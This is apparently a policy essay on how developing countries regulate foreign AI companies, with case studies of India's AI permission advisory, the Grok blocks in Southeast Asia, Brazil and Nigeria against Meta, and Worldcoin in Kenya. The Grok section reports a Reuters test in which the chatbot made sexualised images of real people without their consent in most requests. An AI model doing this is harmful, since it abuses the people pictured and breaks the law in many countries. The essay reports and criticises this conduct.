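The enforcement records of Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection authorities support Sidney's argument, because an AI commissioner with no staff could not match either one. Over six years Kenya's authority handled more than 13,000 complaints, issued 459 formal decisions and took 206 enforcement actions, according to Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*. Lenders, employers and a bank have had to pay people compensation. Nigeria's authority fined a large commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024.

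Those figures also show the limits of relying on older laws. The Kenyan authority issued about one formal decision for every 28 complaints, although it may have settled or dismissed many of the others. In November 2026 a High Court judge set aside one of its compensation orders and doubted that the data protection act lets the authority award compensation. A data protection law also offers little protection against a diagnostic tool that handles patients' data lawfully but fails to detect their tumours.

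Rules in richer countries can also lack legal force. Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. They count the Kenyan and Nigerian drafts among the most demanding in the sample. Sidney accepts that good drafting is not enough. He thinks African governments lack leverage, meaning the market size, purchasing power and audit capacity that would make companies obey. He agrees with the pessimists about audit capacity, but he has found that a poor state can use purchasing cheaply, because a ministry can refuse to buy a system without inspecting everyone else's.

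### How to use a small budget

Chowdhury and Das would start with a single regulator that has enough money and authority. The OECD advises governments to consider strengthening existing bodies before creating new ones. A government can follow both recommendations by giving the main responsibility to its data protection authority, as Brazil's Senate proposed. That agency already has investigators and experience holding companies to account. It would need new legal powers to deal with harms that don't involve personal data, and the Kenyan judgment shows the risk of leaving those powers out of the statute itself. It would also need more staff, or AI cases would join the backlog of privacy complaints.

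Concentrating on two or three sectors makes a larger difference. Suppose a regulator has 12 officials who work in pairs, and each audit takes a pair one month. They can finish 72 audits a year, so if the law covers 900 systems across the economy, auditing each one once will take twelve and a half years. If the regulator starts with the 70 systems that decide loans and hospital treatment, it can audit them all every year.

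Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, for example, requires technical documents before a company can register medical software. If the software uses machine learning, the documents must cover its training data and performance tests. Companies must then report on performance every year. Registration lasts five years and costs from $250 for a low-risk local product to $2,500 for a high-risk foreign one. A hundred registrations at the higher fee would bring in $250,000, enough to pay six of the specialists in the earlier example for a year. The main danger of regulating by sector is that the government chooses the sectors. It may start with private lenders and never reach its own police, although Chowdhury and Das list facial recognition without legal authority as a harm already happening.

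Training officials is cheap, and they need it before their departments start using AI. Training helps less if the people trained leave within a year, so a government would get more from 10 permanent specialists than from a short course for 500 civil servants. Some of the Nigerian lawyers recommended partnerships with companies to fill the gaps in knowledge. Companies have that knowledge, but a regulator that learns how to judge a product from the firm that sells it will have trouble judging it independently.

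A right to sue would relieve officials of some enforcement work. Latif objects that Kenya's bill creates duties but gives injured people no new claim for damages, so enforcement depends entirely on whether the commissioner acts. Lawsuits are slow and many victims can't afford them, but a few successful claims against lenders could change how others behave at no cost to the regulator.

Sharing a testing laboratory makes the most sense for work that is the same in every country. If a laboratory costs $2 million a year, ten countries could pay $200,000 each and stop competing for the same few experts. African researchers in the Masakhane community have already built some of the tests a shared laboratory would need. Since 2018 they have developed open tests for more than 100 African languages, which a regulator could use to check whether a health chatbot gives worse advice in Hausa than in English.

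Governments should not wait for a continental treaty before sharing a laboratory. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data took nine years to come into force, and Kimumwe counts only 16 ratifications, although 40 countries have their own data protection laws. Three or four regulators could share a laboratory under a simple agreement, but they would have to decide in advance what happens when a product fails. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on the results, so each country would still need its own official who could order the product off the market.

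## Developing countries: power over foreign AI companies

For most developing countries, the AI companies, their models and their servers are all abroad. Even a well-staffed regulator that orders a product off the market may therefore have no one to fine or assets to seize if the company ignores the order. Several governments have still changed what foreign technology companies do, though some of the changes were small or short-lived.

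### How far a national law reaches

Developing countries can easily write laws that cover foreign companies, but collecting penalties from those companies is harder. Brazil's data protection law applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in Brazil, and Kenya's and Nigeria's laws have similar clauses. Suppose Ghana fines a Californian company $1 million because its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If the company has no office or bank account in Ghana, the regulator would need an American court to collect the money, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines.

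Ghana could instead cut the company off from its Ghanaian customers by telling internet providers to block the chatbot. The strength of that threat depends on how much the Ghanaian market is worth to the company. If the company earns $3 million a year in Ghana and the safety tests Ghana wants would cost $8 million a year, it will leave, and Ghanaians will lose the service. Very small countries have even less to bargain with. Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* describes making AI policy for the Cayman Islands, whose 89,000 people use the same platforms as people in London and New York.

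A developing country's order to a foreign AI company has no effect on an open-weight model that a hospital has already downloaded. The company's own government can also interrupt access to a closed model without consulting the countries that use it, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model. A recent reply from Google's Gemini chatbot had included the claim that some experts described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

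The ministry relied on rules that protect platforms from liability for their users' content as long as they take certain precautions. Those rules did not mention approving AI models. The advisory gave no criteria for "unreliable" and no procedure for requesting permission. Start-ups and investors protested, and within days the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms needed permission. On 15 March a new advisory dropped the requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models instead.

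The rule failed even though India is a large market, with hundreds of millions of internet users. The ministry had announced a licensing system without a statute to authorize it or an office to run it. Google did restrict Gemini's answers about elections in India that month, but it was introducing similar limits in other countries.

### Blocking Grok

Two years later, India had more success with a narrower demand. People on the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026) reports that on 2 January India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and management. Nine days later, government sources said that X had accepted its mistake and that around 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked, according to LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake',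 assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, as Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. Indonesia acted on 10 January under a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services. RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026) explains that Article 9 forbids these services to contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. "Facilitate" covers a tool that makes an illegal image as well as a website that hosts one, so the ministry didn't need an AI law.

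Malaysia gave the company more warning. Its communications regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that the replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. User reporting does little for a woman who discovers an image after her colleagues have seen it. The regulator called the replies insufficient and restricted access to Grok on 11 January. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

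By then X had announced limits to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X confirmed it had put the required measures in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February. In a letter to the minister, X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). The ministry said it would keep checking these measures and could block Grok again. xAI also promised the Philippines a version modified for the local market, with a "total exclusion of pornographic content" (Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

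The best evidence on whether Grok really changed is a Reuters experiment described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, after Malaysia had lifted its block. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request.

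The experiment shows that an announcement from X was weak evidence of what Grok would do, yet Malaysia relied largely on the company's assurances when it lifted its block. Grok may have refused more of these requests in Jakarta, because the reporters were in the United States and Britain and X had announced stricter limits for countries where such images are illegal. Even a regulator with a few staff could send Grok a hundred similar requests from a local connection before restoring access, and repeat the test every month.

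It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved by themselves. X announced its limits four days after Indonesia acted, but Britain was also investigating and other governments were complaining. Indonesia and Malaysia probably added to the pressure, and they protected their residents sooner than richer countries did.

### Brazil and Nigeria against Meta

Brazil's data protection authority used a different power, which lets it issue preventive measures while it investigates. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts, which a new privacy policy had allowed since 26 June. It thought that users had received too little information, that objecting was too difficult and that the policy put children's data at risk.

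The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta's revenue that year was about $450 million a day, so it took in enough to cover the daily fine in less than two seconds. Meta obeyed anyway and switched off some of its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. A long dispute with the regulator would have cost it far more than the fine, because Brazil has more than 100 million Facebook users and Meta wanted to launch its AI assistant there.

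The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, provide a simpler objection form and exclude the accounts of people under 18. Brazil had won better terms for its users in two months, but Meta could still train on the posts of adults who did not object.

Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission began investigating WhatsApp in May 2021, after WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy, and fined Meta $220 million in July 2024. One of its complaints was that Nigerians had less control over their data than Europeans did. Two other Nigerian agencies fined Meta $37.5 million over advertising and $32.8 million over data protection. The case tested whether a company of Meta's size would submit to an African regulator, though it was not about AI.

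Meta appealed, and a tribunal upheld the $220 million fine in April 2025. The company had warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. It did not do so in the months that followed, and in October lawyers told a court that Meta and the data protection commission were settling the $32.8 million case. The fines held up better than most people would have predicted in 2021. It is less clear how much control Nigerians gained over their data, the subject of the original complaint.

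### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin photographed people's irises with a metal orb to prove that they were human, and paid them in cryptocurrency. In May 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner told its developer, Tools for Humanity, to stop collecting this data, but the scanning continued. After the project launched globally on 24 July, Kenyans queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50. The interior ministry announced a suspension on 2 August, police raided a Worldcoin warehouse that week, and the scanning stopped.

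The company had ignored a letter, but the police could not be ignored because it needed orbs, staff and queues of people in Kenya. The case therefore gives some reason to think that controls on facial recognition cameras and delivery robots can work. It is little evidence about services that come over the internet, such as chatbots, which need no equipment, staff or queues in the country.

Only a private lawsuit dealt with the data Worldcoin had already collected. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the company had collected it unlawfully, without properly assessing the risks, and that people had not validly consented because the company had paid them. The judge ordered Worldcoin to delete the data within seven days under the commissioner's supervision.

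### What made companies comply

| Case | Power used | Time taken | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, permission for AI models | Advisory under platform liability rules | Withdrawn after 14 days | Labels replaced permission | No |
| Indonesia, Grok | Ministerial regulation on online services | 22-day block | Written promises and limits on image tools | Depends on continued checks |
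| Malaysia, Grok | Communications law | Block 8 days after the first notice, lifted after 12 more | Safeguards that X confirmed | Depends on continued checks |
| Brazil, Meta | Preventive order under data protection law | 6 days to act, 59 to settle | Clearer notice, easier objection, no children's data | Conditions did, suspension did not |
| Nigeria, Meta | Competition and consumer law, among others | 38 months to the first fine | Large penalties | First fine survived an appeal |
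| Kenya, Worldcoin | Government suspension, then a court order | 9 days after launch; 21 months more for the court | Scanning stopped; order to delete data | Yes, in court |

Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya all got quick results from orders that stopped an activity before the dispute over it was settled. Each government could also say exactly what the company had to fix. A fine works more slowly because the company can appeal before it pays, although Nigeria's was large enough to influence other companies. A small regulator would probably do best with a temporary suspension and a short list of conditions, backed by a fine that grows with the company's revenue.

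Rules are easier to enforce against a foreign company that has a local representative, because a regulator can serve orders on the representative and a court can hold the company to account. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative. X appointed one, paid its fines and returned in October. The court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, so X could not avoid the fines by having little money of its own in Brazil.

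Indonesia requires both domestic and foreign online services to register. In November 2025 it sent warnings to 25 unregistered companies, including OpenAI (MLex's *Indonesia warns OpenAI, Cloudflare, 23 others over registration requirement* (2025)). Okezone's *Belum Mendaftar, 7 PSE Ini Terancam Diblokir Komdigi* (2026) reports that by 22 September 2026, 16 of 25 services that had received notices had registered and two had promised to. The other seven had until 1 October to avoid a possible block. So the threat persuades most companies to register. Registration doesn't show that a product is safe, but it gave Indonesia an established contact at X when the Grok scandal began.

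A government that can imprison a company's local staff can use that threat to influence the company's lawful decisions as well as its unlawful ones. A law can reduce this danger by holding the company liable, and its local representative only if they personally broke the law. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes two Nigerian bills that would require foreign companies that handle Nigerians' data to keep a local office or other fixed presence. A large company can afford that, but a small foreign developer might stop serving Nigeria.

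Government purchasing avoids many of these problems because a supplier that wants the contract has to deal with the state. Since February 2025, Nigerian federal bodies have needed approval from the national IT agency to buy any AI-enabled system worth 10 million naira (about $7,000) or more. The agency could refuse to approve a chatbot for public clinics until the supplier had tested it in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. It could not require this testing when a private clinic bought the same product, and its approval would not make anyone safer if it checked only price and technical fit.

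Regulators can set requirements for private buyers of AI in the industries they already supervise. Nigeria's central bank has issued standards for software that detects money laundering, and these call for an annual independent check of any AI model's accuracy, fairness and bias. A bank that buys such a model from abroad will have to get the access needed for the check from its supplier or choose another supplier. The central bank can punish the Nigerian bank without pursuing the foreign company. Banks have until March 2028 to install the systems, so it is too early to know whether suppliers will cooperate.

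### Data protection authorities as AI regulators

In much of Africa, data protection authorities regulate AI because they already existed. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede count 39 African countries with data protection laws and 33 with an authority to enforce them. Most AI products use personal data, so the laws apply to them without new legislation. In 35 of the countries, people have a right not to face important decisions made solely by a machine, and 32 of the laws require organisations to use data fairly.

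Some authorities have used these powers firmly. Morocco's authority banned the use of facial recognition for seven months in 2019 and extended the ban to the end of 2020 while it consulted the public. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused to let a company use the technology to monitor its employees. Both authorities were dealing with organisations inside their own countries, which had to obey.

Governments are now adding AI rules to their data protection laws. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* reports that Angola is revising its 2011 law to cover credit scoring and other automated decisions. Companies would have to explain the logic behind a decision, and people could challenge it. Foreign companies that have dealt with European privacy law will recognise most of these duties.

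The same article describes an audit of ten credit-scoring systems in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. At one large Nigerian lender, women had a 23% lower approval rate although they repaid 17% better than men. A data protection authority could act on this disparity under a fairness rule, but it would first have to discover it. A woman who is refused a loan sees only her own result. The right to avoid purely automated decisions may not help her either, because the lender can have a clerk approve each score and claim that a person made the decision.

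These laws do not cover harms that don't involve personal data, such as when a farmer uses the wrong dose of pesticide on a chatbot's advice. They also leave a gap when a user consents to data collection for a product that turns out to be harmful. Even where the laws apply, an authority can order a company to delete photographs, but the model may still retain information from them, and few authorities could check whether retraining had removed it. Consumer protection agencies, such as Nigeria's competition and consumer commission, could cover some of these cases because their laws deal with defective and misleading products.

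### When the state blocks its critics

Trajano (2026) explains in *Grok* that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted so quickly because they already had the legal powers and technical equipment from years of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales. A government can use the same equipment against its opponents.

The ministry that blocked Grok has been doing something close to this. SAFEnet, a digital rights group, and Remotivi, a media monitor, documented 127 cases between April and November 2026 in which platforms restricted Indonesians' posts or warned users of a government request. The ministry was involved in 94 of them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Digital censorship of govt criticism rising* (2026). About half of the 127 cases involved posts that criticised the president, the government or its officials. The ministry relies on a March regulation that requires platforms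 to remove urgent material within four hours and covers "disinformation" without defining it. The ministry says journalism and public criticism are exempt.

The numbers come from people who chose to fill in a complaint form, so they don't measure how common such requests are or what share concerns politics. A ministry official said he could not yet identify the 94 cases and that the ministry's own figure could be higher or lower. But the individual examples are troubling. *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026) describes two posts on X that criticised the president for responding slowly to forest fires. X told the users who posted them that the ministry had requested action over allegedly unlawful content.

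Blocking a whole chatbot is at least visible. When Indonesia blocked Grok, users could see that it was gone, the minister gave a reason, and the block ended three weeks later. A private request to a platform is harder to contest, because the platform doesn't always disclose who made it. Pressure on an AI company could be even harder to detect. If a ministry persuaded a chatbot company to soften its answers about the president, no post would disappear and no user would be notified. A government that threatens to block a chatbot should therefore have to publish the changes it demands.

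### What courts can add

On 29 September 2026 Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that the government must send a digital or written notice, with reasons, before it cuts off access to unlawful online material. The court thought this would let the people affected know why the government was acting and challenge it (Wisesa 2026, *MK*). In mid-November the ministry was preparing a notice system but had not said when it would start.

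A notice requirement need not delay an urgent case much, since a ministry can send a notice within an hour. Malaysia sent two before it blocked Grok, and the company's weak replies strengthened the government's case. But notice alone does not stop a bad order. The recipient also needs a judge who will hear the case quickly and a law that defines what the government may block. A short list of blockable content, such as sexual images of real people made without consent, would have covered the Grok case and would give a ministry little excuse to remove complaints about forest fires.

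Courts have also helped regulators. The Kenyan judge ordered Worldcoin to delete data that the suspension had left untouched, and the Nigerian tribunal gave Meta's fine more authority than the commission could have alone. A company can dismiss a minister's order as politics more easily than it can a court's reasoned judgment. These benefits depend on independent courts, and in many of these countries the courts are only partly independent.

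### Bargaining as a region

A group of countries can become too valuable for a company to leave if its members agree on a common rule. In the earlier example, one country brought the company $3 million a year and wanted tests that cost $8 million. If ten such countries required the same tests and accepted the same results, the company would spend the $8 million to keep $30 million a year. If each country required its own $8 million programme, the tests would cost $80 million in total and the company would leave all ten.

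Trajano wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to do this for sexual deepfakes and child protection. Its members could agree on risk assessments, safe design for image tools, quick removal of illegal images and talks with regulators before a product enters the market. Without common standards, Trajano warns, companies will face different rules in different countries, and people in the countries with the weakest rules will have the least protection. Users may also get round national bans. The subject is a sensible place to start, because the region's governments already have a joint declaration on protecting children from online abuse and disagree much less about this subject than about political speech.

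African governments have a longer timetable. The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area requires countries to bring their laws into line within five years of ratifying it, according to TechCabal. Nigeria ratified in November 2025, so its deadline would be about November 2030. West African states also resolved in January 2026 to write a regional framework for AI, but neither the protocol nor the resolution gives anyone the power to order a product off the market.

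Regulators can coordinate without waiting for a treaty. Nigeria's data protection commission joined 60 others in a statement on AI images that show identifiable people without their consent. If even ten of them sent a company the same demand in the same week, with the same tests and deadline, the company would have a larger market at stake than if any one of them acted alone. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines came close to this by accident when they acted against Grok within five days of one another.

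The European Union can demand a lot from foreign AI companies because it is a large bloc. In August 2026 it placed ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online platforms, which allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) adds that the Trump administration has threatened to retaliate against countries whose digital rules target American companies. The EU can absorb a trade dispute that would badly hurt Kenya or Ghana, so a small country that copied its fines would risk more and be less likely to succeed. Acting with neighbours would spread that risk. Writing rules that apply equally to American, Chinese and local products would also help, because Washington would find it harder to call them an attack on American firms.
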